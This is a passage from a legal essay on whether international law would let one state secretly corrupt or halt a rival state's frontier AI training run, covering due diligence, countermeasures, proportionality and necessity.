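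Corfu Channel is the best authority for a wider duty because it concerned mines, which are not an ordinary environmental hazard. Foster also thinks due diligence is becoming a regulatory standard that courts read widely into international law. *Governing AI Agents Globally*, a Just Security post from the nonprofit Partnership on AI, applies due diligence directly to AI. It says states "arguably" have to exercise care when they allow AI agents to be developed and deployed on their territory, whether the harm comes from malfunction or misuse. The "arguably" is fair, because Britain, Israel and New Zealand have all doubted that a binding duty of due diligence applies to cyber operations, where governments have discussed the question for much longer than they have for AI.

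The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm, which are separate from its articles on state responsibility, partly support each side. They cover a low probability of disastrous harm as well as a high probability of lesser harm, so even the 1% estimate by A's experts could be enough to trigger a duty of prevention. However, they apply only to harm caused through an activity's physical consequences, a limit the Commission chose to exclude matters such as a state's economic policy. Overheated equipment or a toxic leak at a data centre would clearly be covered. A model that later helps someone attack A's power grid would be a harder case, because the damage would be physical but the training would contribute to it only indirectly.

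A court would probably find some duty of care in a sufficiently clear case, because it would be strange if a state had to care about fumes crossing its border but could ignore a system it knew was likely to shut down a neighbour's hospitals. A cannot be sure that training a model whose dangers are disputed would be such a case.

Which state owes the duty depends on territory and control, and the chips are in State C. B may have jurisdiction over the laboratory as a company, but on the reasoning in Trail Smelter, C more obviously owes the duty. C may know little beyond the fact that a tenant is using a lot of electricity. A might therefore find that its best no-harm argument is against a country that it has no quarrel with and that lacks the knowledge Corfu Channel requires.

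### What B would have to do wrong

Even if the duty covers AI and binds B, B does not breach it merely because a laboratory creates a risk. Due diligence is an obligation of conduct, so compliance depends on whether B took the care that the risk required. The outcome alone does not show this, because a state can take proper care and still fail to prevent a disaster, or be careless and avoid one by luck.

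Carelessness that has not yet caused harm may breach some parts of the duty but not others. In 2007, in a case about the Srebrenica massacre, the International Court of Justice said that a state breaches its obligation to prevent genocide only if genocide occurs. If the no-harm rule were read the same way, A would not breach it until the catastrophe had happened. But a state can breach the accompanying duties earlier. In 2015 the court found that Costa Rica had violated international law by building a road along the San Juan River without an environmental impact assessment, even though Nicaragua had not proved that the road caused it significant harm.

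A's strongest argument is therefore that B failed to investigate the risk. If B has no system for assessing frontier models, has never asked the laboratory what it is training, and ignores A's requests to consult, A can plausibly allege a breach now, whatever the true risk is. If B requires testing, receives the results and can order a shutdown, A can argue only that B should have weighed the evidence differently. A court would be reluctant to treat that as a failure of care when A's own experts' estimates of the risk range from 1% to 20%.

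Even a successful complaint would justify only a response that fits the breach. A state that has failed to assess a project must assess it, and the purpose of a countermeasure is to press it to do so. The 30 days of wasted computation would not produce an assessment. Pulp Mills supports this limit, since Uruguay's failure to inform Argentina in time did not entitle Argentina to have the mill removed.

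If B's conduct is wrongful because frontier training runs are inherently too dangerous, A's own project probably breaches the same rule. That would not automatically stop A from complaining, but B could cite A's project as evidence that neither state believes in the rule.

### The argument from precaution and the right to life

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, who teach law at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, make the fullest argument that states already have an obligation to deal with extinction risk from AI. They begin with the precautionary principle, as set out in the 1992 Rio Declaration. It says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, states shall not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. They argue that precaution has since spread to public health and hazardous technology, and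 that expert alarm about AI meets the threshold even though experts disagree about the odds. They rely especially on a 2011 opinion in which the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that the duty of due diligence applies once there are plausible indications of risk, before the science is settled.

Druzin and colleagues then turn to human rights law, partly because it has courts and committees that could hear a claim. The right to life does not directly bind companies, but it forbids states to kill arbitrarily and obliges them to protect people from threats that others create. The UN Human Rights Committee extends this duty to reasonably foreseeable threats, even if no one dies, and the European Court of Human Rights has required states to license and supervise dangerous activities such as waste sites. Druzin and colleagues conclude from these authorities that states must regulate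 AI now, but they leave the form of regulation open.

The first step is the most contested, as their footnotes show. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst, who supports a strong version of the principle, wrote in 2007 that in general international law it applies only to the environment. The climate opinion, which came out after their article, supports their argument by making precaution part of due diligence, but again in an environmental case.

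Some of the human rights authorities are also weaker than they look. Druzin and colleagues cite a complaint by Torres Strait Islanders against Australia, in which the Human Rights Committee considered dangers 10 to 15 years away. The committee found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islands, but it upheld the complaint on other rights. People in A would also have to show that B owes them human rights obligations. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights accepts that a state can owe such obligations to people abroad who are harmed by activities on its territory. The European Court of Human Rights refused to accept this in 2024, when young people from Portugal sued 32 other countries over climate change.

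The bigger difficulty for A is that a duty to regulate does not require a state to refrain from building. The European court's cases leave states considerable room to choose their means, and a government that licenses and inspects a laboratory is regulating it. Druzin and colleagues come closest to a prohibition when they suggest shifting the burden of proof to developers, who would have to understand the dangers of their products before putting them on the market. They acknowledge that this reading of precaution does not yet have enough international support, and the International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden in Pulp Mills. The proposal also concerns the sale of a finished product, so a laboratory could train and test a model without breaking the rule if it never released it.

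A could still use the article in diplomacy or in court to support a demand that B investigate the laboratory and explain what safeguards B requires. The article offers much less support for A corrupting the run, and nothing in its argument suggests that one state may secretly enforce another's duty to regulate.

### When a laboratory's conduct belongs to the state

All of this treats B's failure to control the laboratory as B's own wrong. A might prefer to argue that the laboratory's conduct counts as B's, because then A would not need to discuss how much care B took.

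A would then have to show that B instructed, directed or controlled the training itself. Funding is not enough, and neither is a national strategy that the company advances. In the Nicaragua case, the court did not attribute the rebels' conduct in general to the United States, even though the United States had financed, trained and equipped them. A government that gives a laboratory subsidies and cheap electricity has much less control over it than the United States had over the rebels.

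China's AI sector shows how hard it can be to separate state conduct from private conduct. Johnson (2025), writing for the Jamestown Foundation, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches humans across a wide range of tasks, is a top priority in the Communist Party's increasingly centralised technology planning. Johnson cites BIGAI, a Beijing institute created as a flagship of the state-backed effort. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues in its *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but does not guide the Chinese AI community as it does Silicon Valley. Even if Johnson is right, a lawyer would have to examine each laboratory separately. A state institute that exercises governmental authority may count as the state, while a private company with a government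 grant normally does not.

If B's defence ministry trained the model itself, the conduct would undeniably be attributable to B, but A would still have to identify an obligation that the training breached.

### Distillation, theft and hacking

Because the training run looks like a poor candidate for a breach, A may instead cite other things B has done. The obvious examples are things the United States has accused China of doing.

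In September 2026 US agencies warned that Chinese firms were copying American models by distillation, in which a firm sends a model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Lohn (2026), in testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, noted that AI companies often depend on offering access to their technology at extreme scale. This access makes distillation possible without a break-in. The copying may violate the developer's terms of service, but those are a contract with a customer, and a company's breach of contract does not automatically put B in breach of international law. World trade rules require governments to protect trade secrets, but it is hard to call an answer secret when the developer sends it to anyone who pays. WTO members have also agreed to bring such complaints to the organisation instead of judging and punishing breaches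 themselves.

If B's government ran the distillation campaign, the conduct would be attributable to B, but A would still have to identify the rule it broke. A's case would be stronger if the campaign used false identities or stolen accounts, particularly if A regards any unauthorised access as a violation of sovereignty. The campaign could also be closely connected to the training run. If the laboratory was training on answers taken from A's models, stopping the run would interrupt the use of the copied material. Nothing in the invented case suggests this.

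Stealing a model's weights usually requires an intrusion, and an intelligence agency that does so acts for its state. Whether the theft is a wrong depends on the dispute over sovereignty, which leaves A with the dilemma Kurosaki describes. If entry alone is a breach, the theft gives A the prior wrong it needs, but A also needs an excuse for its own entry into C's data centre. If only harmful effects count, A may need no excuse for quietly corrupting the run, but it probably can't use the theft to justify anything more disruptive.

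In 2015, the United States and China reached an understanding against state-supported hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. It was a political commitment, so breaking it would not in itself be an internationally wrongful act. A government that stole a frontier model could also say that it did so for national security, not commercial gain.

Stokes's report, dated 27 August 2026, recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. He argues that China's alleged record of stealing American intellectual property would justify this legally and normatively. In *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, Wilkins (2026) quotes him also discussing sabotage by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and suggesting that a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation.

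The normative argument is easy to follow, but the legal one is incomplete. Past theft can support a countermeasure if it was an internationally wrongful act and the thief still owes reparation, and the countermeasure must aim to obtain that reparation. Taking China's technology in return would be closer to retaliation, and the United States could not hand the knowledge back once China had made reparation. The United States has also been reluctant to call espionage as such unlawful. If it is not unlawful, the United States may need no legal justification for stealing a model, but past Chinese espionage cannot excuse a breach either. Using past theft to justify sabotage would be even harder, because destroying a rival's work returns nothing to the owner of the stolen model.

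Hacking of government networks, the subject of new reports in December 2026, may be a better candidate for the prior wrong that countermeasures require. Reading a ministry's email may be ordinary espionage, but disabling its systems would interfere with governmental functions and breach sovereignty on most published views. The injured party would clearly be the state itself. A would still have to show who was responsible. If the intruders worked for a contractor, A would need evidence that B directed or controlled the operation.

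Suppose A has that evidence. A countermeasure need not concern the same subject as the wrong, so A could in principle respond to hacking by interfering with something unrelated, within the limits of proportionality. But its aim must be to make B stop the hacking or repair the damage. If A would carry on after B's hackers withdrew because it still feared the model, the hacking was a pretext. A could at least end the ten-day stoppage early. Silent corruption is harder to defend, because the laboratory cannot recover the lost days and B cannot comply with a demand it does not know about.

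### Wrongs that have not happened yet

State A might reply that it cannot wait for a breach that could end everything. That is an argument for necessity, but the law of countermeasures has no general exception for wrongs that a state only expects.

The International Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in 1997, in a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube. Czechoslovakia had been building works that would let it divert the river on its own. Hungary announced in May 1992 that it was ending the treaty, and Czechoslovakia diverted the river that October. The court held that Czechoslovakia broke the treaty only when it diverted the water. The construction was only preparation for a wrongful act, so Hungary's announcement had come too early. The court was discussing the end of a treaty, but its reasoning applies easily to countermeasures.

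A training run resembles the construction more than the diversion, because the laboratory's engineers are preparing a system that somebody may later use unlawfully or fail to control. If B's armed forces plan to use it for an illegal attack, the attack will be a wrong when it happens, and an earlier threat of force might also be one, but the training run is neither an attack nor a threat. A has a stronger case if it relies on a breach that has already happened, such as B's failure to assess the run.

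### Who may respond, and who pays for a mistake

Even a breach by B does not entitle every state to take countermeasures. Under Article 42 of the ILC Articles, a state is injured if the obligation was owed to it individually. If the obligation is owed to a group of states or to the whole international community, a state is injured only if the breach specially affects it or radically changes the position of all the other states to which the obligation is owed. The Commission's example of such a radical change is the breach of a disarmament treaty, where each party holds back because the others do.

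A claim that B is endangering humanity fits this scheme badly. If the danger is the same for everyone, A will find it hard to argue that it is specially affected. If B hacked A's ministries, A would easily meet the test, but that wrong has little to do with the training run. A future treaty limiting large training runs might well work like a disarmament treaty, so that one party's secret run could injure all the others.

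If A had not been injured itself, it could rely on Article 48, which lets any state invoke responsibility for a breach of an obligation owed to the international community as a whole. In the climate opinion the court placed the duty to prevent significant harm to the climate system in that category, so a court that extended the duty to AI might do the same. A could then demand that B stop the breach and guarantee not to repeat it. The law is unsettled on whether A could also take countermeasures. Article 54 preserves the right of states in A's position to take "lawful measures", a phrase the Commission chose because governments could not agree on what was lawful. Estonia said in 2019 that states may take countermeasures in support of a victim of a cyber operation, and France rejected the idea the same year. Many states that Russia had not attacked froze its central bank's assets in 2022,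 which is some evidence for Estonia's view, though they did not all describe the freeze as a countermeasure.

A also has to be right about the facts. In 2016 Brian Egan, then the US State Department's legal adviser, said that a state does not need absolute certainty about who carried out a cyber operation, but must act reasonably on the information it has. That is sensible guidance for deciding whether to respond, but it does not protect a government that turns out to be wrong. According to the Commission's commentary on Article 49, a state that takes countermeasures on its own assessment does so at its own risk, and may be responsible for a wrongful act if the assessment was incorrect.

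The hackers might have worked for someone else, B might have inspected the laboratory without announcing it, or the duty A relied on might not exist. In any of these cases, A could not plead countermeasures and, unless another excuse applied, would owe reparation for its own breach. The lost computing time alone comes to $86.4 million for the silent corruption or $48 million for the stoppage, and A's sincere belief in its experts' estimates would not reduce what it owed.

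## Whether a countermeasure can be secret

Suppose that State A is responding to a prior wrong by State B. Hackers from B's armed forces broke into A's tax ministry, shut down its systems for a week and caused $30 million of damage. They are still breaking in, and A can prove who they are. B must therefore stop the hacking and pay for the damage. A wants to press B to do both by interfering with the laboratory's training run, and would prefer that nobody ever found out.

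Articles 49 to 53 of the ILC Articles set the conditions for countermeasures. A countermeasure can excuse only A's breach of an obligation to B, most likely the duty not to intervene in B's affairs, and not a breach of C's rights.

### Two countermeasures that reached judges

One of the two leading decisions began with a dispute over the size of an aircraft. In 1978 Pan American wanted to fly from the American west coast to Paris via London, where passengers would change from a Boeing 747 to a smaller 727. France objected that its 1946 aviation agreement with the United States did not allow the change. According to the United Nations' official text of the decision, *Case concerning the Air Service Agreement of 27 March 1946* (1978), French police surrounded the 727 at Orly airport on 3 May and sent it back to London without letting anyone off.

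The United States proposed binding arbitration the next day. It also began preparing a response. On 9 May its aviation regulator ordered French airlines to file their timetables. On 31 May the regulator issued an order that would stop Air France's three weekly flights between Paris and Los Angeles from 12 July, for as long as France kept Pan American out. The two governments signed an arbitration agreement on 11 July, and the United States never enforced the ban.

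In the *Air Services Agreement Case* (1978), the Arbitral Tribunal decided that Pan American could change aircraft in London. It also found, in an advisory part of the ruling, that the United States had been entitled to respond as it did. The tribunal required a countermeasure to have "some degree of equivalence" with the breach. To judge this, it weighed the principle at stake as well as the airlines' losses, since the United States had made similar agreements with many other countries. On that basis it found the American measure not clearly disproportionate, although one of the three arbitrators, Paul Reuter, had serious doubts. The tribunal said a countermeasure should be "a wager on the wisdom, not on the weakness of the other Party". It would not forbid countermeasures during negotiations, but it wanted states to use them with moderation and make a genuine effort to settle.

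France knew which flights it stood to lose, from what date, and what it had to do to keep them, so it could respond to the pressure. It agreed to arbitration in principle four days after the first American order. The pressure may not have caused that agreement, because the United States had offered arbitration before applying any.

The other leading decision is the Danube case of 1997, in which the International Court of Justice considered whether Czechoslovakia could defend its diversion of the river as a countermeasure. Hungary had broken the treaty first, by refusing to complete the project, and the diversion was aimed at Hungary, but the defence failed because the court found the diversion disproportionate. By taking control of a shared river, Czechoslovakia had deprived Hungary of its fair share of the water, with lasting effects on the ecology of the riverside. The International Law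 Commission pointed out in its commentary that the court considered the kind of right Hungary had lost as well as the amount of harm. The court also said that a measure meant to induce compliance must be reversible, but it did not need to decide whether the diversion was.

### What A has to tell B first

Before A takes countermeasures, Article 52 requires it to call on B to stop the hacking and pay for the damage, tell B that it has decided to take countermeasures, and offer to negotiate. A may skip the notice and the offer if it needs urgent countermeasures to preserve its rights. The Commission made no such exception for the call to stop and pay.

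A should have little trouble making the call. Dias (2024), in *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, explains that the call needs no particular form and that no fixed waiting period follows it. Even a general condemnation might be enough if it covers the wrong in question. James Crawford, who led the Commission's work on the final text, thought the requirement to make the call followed from the purpose of countermeasures, because a state may not realise that it is breaking the law. B's foreign minister, for example, may not know what the military hackers are doing.

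States have usually made the demand even in urgent cases. Dias cites a 1992 study by Gaetano Arangio-Ruiz, an earlier head of the Commission's project, which found that the overwhelming majority of states had called on the wrongdoer first. The exceptions were cases such as asset freezes, where the two sides were already trading accusations and another demand would have added nothing.

Whether A can skip the warning as well depends on what counts as urgent. The Commission had in mind a wrongdoer that moves its money out of the injured state's banks as soon as it hears that a freeze is coming. A can similarly argue that a warning would prompt the laboratory to check its security and shut A out. The exception for urgency also protects A's right to take countermeasures, so the risk of losing the means to act can count as urgent.

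This argument has two weaknesses. First, the Commission's examples are temporary freezes and stay orders, which keep things as they are while the dispute continues. Stopping the data centre for ten days is a little like that, but corrupting the run is not. Second, A may have other ways to press B. If it can freeze B's assets without warning, it is hard to see why it must get into the laboratory's network before anyone notices.

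### What governments have said about warnings

Britain has argued for a wider exception. In 2018 its attorney general said that Britain is not always legally obliged to notify a hostile state before taking countermeasures against a covert cyber intrusion, because the law could not require a state to expose highly sensitive capabilities. He added that the secrecy itself must be necessary and proportionate to the original wrong. In 2021 the government extended the exception to any countermeasure that depends on covert cyber capabilities. It also said that a state might not have to call on the offending state to comply.

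Austria and the Czech Republic have stayed closer to the Commission's text. The Czech Republic's *Position paper on the application of international law in cyberspace* (2024) requires the injured state to call on the wrongdoer, then give notice and offer to negotiate, but lets the injured state act without notice in urgent cases. Austria agrees, and thinks urgent cases may be particularly common in cyberspace.

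CCDCOE, the Estonian centre behind the Tallinn Manual, has a Cyber Law Toolkit page, *Countermeasures*, that collects these and other positions governments had published by mid-2024. The main differences are as follows.

| Government | Must the injured state first call on the wrongdoer to comply? | Must it warn of the countermeasure? |
|---|---|---|
| Austria (2024), Czech Republic (2024) | Yes | Yes, unless the case is urgent |
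| France (2019), Netherlands (2019), Sweden (2022) | No clear exception | Yes, unless the case is urgent |
| Norway (2021) | Normally, with the grounds for blaming that state | Yes, unless a warning would expose methods or defeat the measure |
| Italy (2021), Switzerland (2021) | Yes, unless it must act immediately | Yes, unless it must act immediately |
| United States (2021) | Generally, unless the case is urgent | Not addressed separately |
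| Israel (2020) | Not addressed | No absolute duty |
| United Kingdom (2021) | Not always, if the intrusion or the response is covert | Not always, on the same grounds |
| Costa Rica (2023) | Yes, unless this would defeat the purpose | Yes, unless this would defeat the purpose |

Some governments' positions do not fit in the table. Canada says that state practice still has to define the notice requirement for cyberspace. Brazil doubts whether the Commission's rules on countermeasures are customary law.

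Dias argues that the existing rules already leave enough room for covert action. On this view, the injured state must still call on the other state to comply. It can omit the advance warning, even when nothing is urgent, if a warning would defeat the purpose of the measure and the two states can still settle the dispute peacefully. It can then give notice and offer to negotiate after the measure has begun. This is a reasonable reading, since several governments have long denied that custom strictly requires advance notice. It also gives A most of what the British position would give it, though A would have to make one diplomatic protest about the hacking.

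Chinese and European specialists reached a similar result in *Countermeasures in Cyberspace* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2024). They agreed that the call to comply applies to cyber operations without exception, but disagreed about negotiation. The European team would drop the warning if it revealed sensitive methods. In return for that freedom, the Chinese team proposed that the injured state should always try to settle the dispute first, even in an urgent case, because it can always at least ask to negotiate.

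These views have had little testing. States rarely describe their actions as countermeasures, so most of the evidence is statements about what they believe the law allows. But if A has protested about the hacking and can show why a warning would have ruined the operation, many of these governments would find it hard to object solely because A gave no warning.

### Surprise, hidden methods and permanent denial

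"Secret" can mean that A gives no warning, that it never explains how it got in, or that it never admits to the operation. Governments have mostly discussed the lack of warning.

Hiding the method is the easiest of these to defend. Chen and colleagues say the injured state need not specify which countermeasures it plans, though doing so may make B more likely to comply. The Czech Republic says the injured state need not disclose its evidence, and Norway and Finland say much the same. A would have to tell B that it holds B responsible for the hacking, but it could keep secret how it traced the hackers and reached the laboratory's systems.

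The published positions offer no comparable support for permanent denial. Britain's argument concerns *prior* notice, and a government that gives no warning can still explain itself afterwards. Norway's exception is also for acting "without prior notification". Dias's test depends on whether the two states can still settle the dispute, and B can hardly do so if it does not know that A has taken a countermeasure.

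### Pressure that the target does not notice

Article 49 poses a more basic problem, because it allows A to take countermeasures only to induce B to comply. B cannot be induced unless it knows that it is under pressure, that the pressure comes from A, and what A wants. If the engineers mistake the corruption for a software bug, B will never connect the laboratory's $86.4 million loss with the tax ministry, and the hackers will carry on.

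The Chinese team in Chen and colleagues came close to this point while discussing proportionality. They argued that a countermeasure exerts pressure more through the harm the wrongdoer perceives than through the actual harm. By that measure, the silent corruption is about the worst countermeasure A could design, because it causes a large loss but exerts no pressure.

A could reply that a countermeasure does not always have to change anyone's mind. Dias argues that "induce" can include securing compliance directly, for instance by disabling the computers launching an unlawful attack. Such an operation works whether or not the attacker understands what has happened. The Netherlands gives the example of shutting down networks that another state is using for a cyberattack, and Norway gives the example of disrupting a state's ability to interfere in an election. This reading is contestable because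 of the words "only" and "in order to induce" in Article 49, but it explains how a secret countermeasure can serve its purpose.

It does not help A here. The laboratory's chips are not attacking the tax ministry, so spoiling the run does not stop the hacking. Nor does it bring A any of the $30 million. Dias accepts that a measure which cannot achieve cessation or reparation is unnecessary and therefore unlawful.

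A would have a better case if the training run itself breached a treaty between A and B banning runs of this size, though no such treaty exists. Stopping a run that B was secretly conducting would then enforce the treaty, even if B never learned why its machines had failed. A would still have needed to call on B to comply, and a ten-day stoppage would enforce the ban for only ten days.

A might also announce that anyone who hacks its ministries should expect trouble with their AI projects, and hope that B makes the connection when a training run fails. But training runs also fail for ordinary reasons, so B might blame A for a software fault. B might also blame another rival for A's sabotage and retaliate against a state that had done nothing.

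### A private message and what it costs

A's best answer is to tell B's government privately, since Article 52 requires notice to the responsible state and does not mention the public. A's ambassador could tell B's foreign minister that A holds B responsible for the hacking, that it has begun countermeasures, and that it will end them when the hacking stops and B pays. The ambassador could offer talks at the same time. B would then know who was applying the pressure and how to end it, without the press or A's other rivals finding out.

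The message could even avoid mentioning the laboratory. B would then know only that A was doing something to it somewhere, which might worry B more than the truth would. Such a message probably satisfies the minimum in Article 52, but B would find it hard to tell whether A had kept its promise to stop. B would also start searching for the operation, and an AI laboratory is an obvious place to check.

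The message has real costs for A:

- B now has an admission. It can publish it, show it to C, or use it in court to prove who was responsible, which is often the hardest part of a case about a cyber operation.
- The laboratory will probably find and close whatever access A was using, and A may not be able to get in again.
- A has named its price. If B pays it, A has to stop, even if it cares much more about the model than about the tax ministry.

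A state that wanted only to end the hacking might accept these drawbacks, but one using the hacking as an excuse to slow a rival would probably find the last one unacceptable.

The message creates a further difficulty for silent corruption, which has to be known about to put pressure on B but harms the laboratory only while it is undetected. Once B passes on the warning, the laboratory can go back to a clean copy, leaving A with little to bargain with except the threat of doing it again. The stoppage avoids this problem because B can know all about it and still want it to end, much as France could have known that its Los Angeles flights were grounded and still wanted them to resume.

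### Comparing the losses

Article 51 requires a countermeasure to be commensurate with the injury, taking into account the gravity of the wrong and the rights in question. The financial losses are the easier part to compare. The figures below use the laboratory's rent of $2.88 million a day and A's injury of $30 million, and add two variations on the silent corruption. In one, A tells B about the corruption after ten days. In the other, the corruption begins on the first day and nobody finds it until the 90-day run ends.

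| Operation | Laboratory's loss | Total loss | Total compared with A's injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption, disclosed after 10 days | $28.8 million | $28.8 million | 0.96 times |
| Ten-day stoppage | $28.8 million | $48 million | 1.6 times |
| Corruption, found after 30 days | $86.4 million | $86.4 million | 2.9 times |
| Corruption, found after 90 days | $259.2 million | $259.2 million | 8.6 times |

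A can decide how long the stoppage lasts, but how long a silent corruption lasts depends on when the laboratory's engineers notice it. The operation could cause a loss nearly three times A's own injury or more than eight times, and A would learn which only afterwards. Telling B after ten days would reduce the loss to roughly the size of the injury.

Judges in both leading cases looked beyond the amounts, so the ratios alone do not settle whether a response is proportionate. A can argue that it may cause a somewhat larger financial loss in return, because closing a tax ministry for a week interferes with the basic work of government, which is worse than wasting a company's computing time. Under the reasoning in Air Services, even the 30-day corruption might not be clearly disproportionate. But Article 51 is stricter and requires the response to be commensurate. The Commission chose that wording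 because it feared that a test of whether the response was clearly excessive would leave too much room for abuse.

B can use the same reasoning. A wants to interfere with this run because it believes the model could change the balance of power between states. If A is right, B is losing something far more valuable than rented chips, and A should not price the harm at $2 per chip-hour. If the model is just a commercial product, that price is fair, but A has much less reason to sabotage it. The Danube judgment favours B, since Czechoslovakia lost because of the kind of right it had taken from Hungary.

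Several governments, including the United States, Japan and Ireland, have said that proportionality should also reflect what it takes to make the wrongdoer comply. On that view, A could cause more harm than it suffered if milder pressure would fail. Dias objects that this could excuse punitive measures, and the International Law Commission treated proportionality as a limit that applies even when a measure serves its proper purpose. Even the governments' view would not justify additional harm from a secret operation, because harm that B does not notice adds no pressure to comply.

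The other customers' $19.2 million also counts against the stoppage, because the Commission allowed for the position of other affected states in judging proportionality. Germany has warned that cyber countermeasures are especially likely to have unwanted side effects and that states must be particularly careful with them.

### What A can undo

Article 49's requirement that A be able to resume the suspended obligation is easy to satisfy if read literally. A can leave the network and go back to respecting B's rights, whatever state the model is in. But the Commission also said that states should as far as possible choose measures with reversible effects, and that irreparable damage could amount to punishment.

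The effects of the stoppage are mostly reversible. When the power comes back, the laboratory loads its last saved copy and continues from roughly where it left off. After the silent corruption, it has to redo 30 days of work, which takes another 43.2 million chip-hours. The loss could be larger if the engineers cannot tell when the corruption began, because they may have to go back to an older copy than they need to.

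B could not recover the time it lost to either operation. It could later pay for more chips, but it could not get back a month in which a competitor released its model first. This loss alone does not make either operation unlawful. Dias gives lost aviation revenue as an example of irreversible harm that a lawful countermeasure may cause. Denmark acknowledges that it is unclear what reversibility means for cyber operations.

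Whether A had a choice matters more. If several lawful measures would be effective, A must prefer one it can reverse, such as an asset freeze or, if no treaty rules it out, a temporary ban on B's airlines. To justify corrupting the run, A would have to show that these measures would have failed and that an operation B might mistake for a software fault would have worked.

### What stays forbidden

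Article 50 forbids countermeasures that breach certain obligations, however serious the prior wrong. Besides the ban on force, these obligations cover fundamental human rights, humanitarian rules against reprisals, and other peremptory norms. Governments and scholars disagree about which human rights are fundamental, but all include the right to life. If the stoppage cut off a hospital's patient records and somebody died, A could not cite the hacking of its tax ministry to excuse a violation of that right. A might still argue that it owed no such duty to a patient abroad.

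A must also respect any procedure it has agreed with B for settling the dispute, and it may not violate the legal protection of B's diplomats or their premises, archives and documents. It could expel B's ambassador, which needs no legal justification, but it could not break into the embassy's files to find out how B had reacted to the private message. The Commission reasoned that if states could target diplomats in this way, every embassy's staff would in effect be hostages, and governments would lose their means of talking when they most needed it.

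### When A has to stop

Under Article 53, A must end its countermeasures as soon as B has stopped the hacking and made reparation. Even before B has made reparation, Article 52 requires A to suspend them without undue delay if the hacking has stopped and the dispute is before a court or tribunal that can bind both states. A dispute is before the International Court of Justice as soon as a state files a valid application, but an arbitral tribunal has to be set up first, which can take months. A can resume its countermeasures if B refuses to take part in the proceedings in good faith.

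A can end the stoppage simply by restoring the service. Leaving the network would not end the corruption, because the damage is already in the model and the laboratory is still paying $2.88 million a day to train on top of it. To stop the harm, A would have to tell B that the run was corrupted and which saved copies were sound. A government that never intended to admit anything could not do that, so it would have started a countermeasure it could not properly end.

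Once B has complied, A can no longer use the law of countermeasures to justify stopping the laboratory from finishing its model, however dangerous A's experts believe the model to be.

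## Pleas of necessity that states and courts accepted or rejected

State A would plead necessity if State B had done nothing wrong, or if B had stopped its hacking and paid for the damage but A still feared the model. *Necessity in International Law* (Manton, 2016) describes necessity as a defence for a state that breaks its obligation to a "less imperilled State". Governments have made versions of this argument for about two centuries, but judges have rarely accepted it.

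### What Article 25 requires

Article 25 of the ILC Articles starts from a ban: a state may not invoke necessity unless it satisfies every condition. In plain words, these are:

1. The state must be protecting an essential interest.
2. A grave and imminent peril must threaten that interest.
3. The breach must be the only way to protect it.
4. The breach must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the state owes the obligation, or of the international community as a whole.
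5. The obligation must not rule out the plea, either expressly or by implication.
6. The state must not have contributed to the situation.

In its commentary, the International Law Commission chose not to define an "essential" interest, but gave the environment, the survival of the state and the safety of civilians as examples. The interest may also belong to the international community.

A state pleading necessity must prove the peril objectively, so a sincere fear is not enough. The International Law Commission accepted that experts may disagree about a peril, especially one involving the environment or the safety of large structures. A plea can succeed despite some uncertainty if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril.

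The plea fails under the third condition if the state had a lawful alternative, including cooperation with other states or action through international organisations. A state that has to break a rule may do only what is strictly necessary.

The fourth condition requires the state's interest to outweigh all others on a reasonable assessment, and the state's own view is not decisive. An obligation can implicitly rule out the plea if states designed it for emergencies, as they did with some humanitarian rules for armed conflict. Contributing to the situation counts against a state only if the contribution was substantial.

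### From survival to essential interests

The older plea of necessity covered much less. Emer de Vattel, an eighteenth-century Swiss writer on the law of nations, thought that a starving nation could make its neighbours sell it food, and could take the food by force if they refused. In 1832 Portugal seized treaty-protected British property to supply troops fighting an insurgency. The British government's lawyer advised that the treaty did not stop Portugal from using means indispensable to its safety or even its existence.

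Five years later British forces crossed into New York State and destroyed the *Caroline*, an American ship that was supplying rebels in Canada. Lawyers usually cite the incident as a precedent for self-defence, but the Commission treated it as one for necessity because the law on the use of force was very different then. Both governments eventually agreed that an overpowering necessity could suspend the duty to respect another state's territory, but they never agreed that Britain had faced one.

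In *On the Use and Abuse of Necessity*, Sloane (2012), a law professor at Boston University, argues that these precedents support only a right to preserve the state's existence. He found no plea that had succeeded on other grounds before the cases about Argentina's financial crisis. He also objects that the authority for treating the plea as customary law is circular. The International Court of Justice relied on the International Law Commission's draft in 1997, the Commission cited the court in support of its final text, and the court cited that text in 2004.

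One of Sloane's examples is the Russian Indemnity case of 1912. The Ottoman Empire had delayed paying Russia compensation for war losses, and it blamed insurrections and a desperate shortage of money. The arbitrators rejected this plea because paying about 6 million francs would not have endangered the empire's existence. Sloane thinks the empire might well have won under Article 25, which requires only that an essential interest be at stake. This seems doubtful, because the arbitrators also found that the empire could have borrowed the money on reasonable terms, so delaying payment was not its only option.

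Schaller (2017), in *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures*, also reads these early cases as requiring a threat to the state's existence. But he has no doubt that the plea itself is part of customary law, and he says the modern plea breaks completely with the old right of self-preservation. Sloane's account of the early cases is persuasive, but his doubts have had little effect on courts. A government that pleads necessity today should expect judges to apply Article 25.

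The old version was stricter in some ways, but it did not require a state whose survival was at stake to weigh its own interest against the harm to others. The danger of this became clear in August 1914, when Germany invaded neutral Belgium and Luxembourg and its chancellor told the Reichstag that necessity knows no law. He admitted in the same speech that the invasion was wrong, and promised to make amends once Germany had achieved its military aims. The Commission's commentary calls the occupation perhaps the classic abuse of the plea.

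James Crawford of the Commission placed necessity at the "outer edge of the tolerance of international law for otherwise wrongful conduct", as Schaller recalls. The state harmed may have done nothing wrong, and the state that benefits from the plea is the first to decide that the danger is serious enough, so judges have good reason to check that decision closely.

### Seals, oil, halibut and Kosovo

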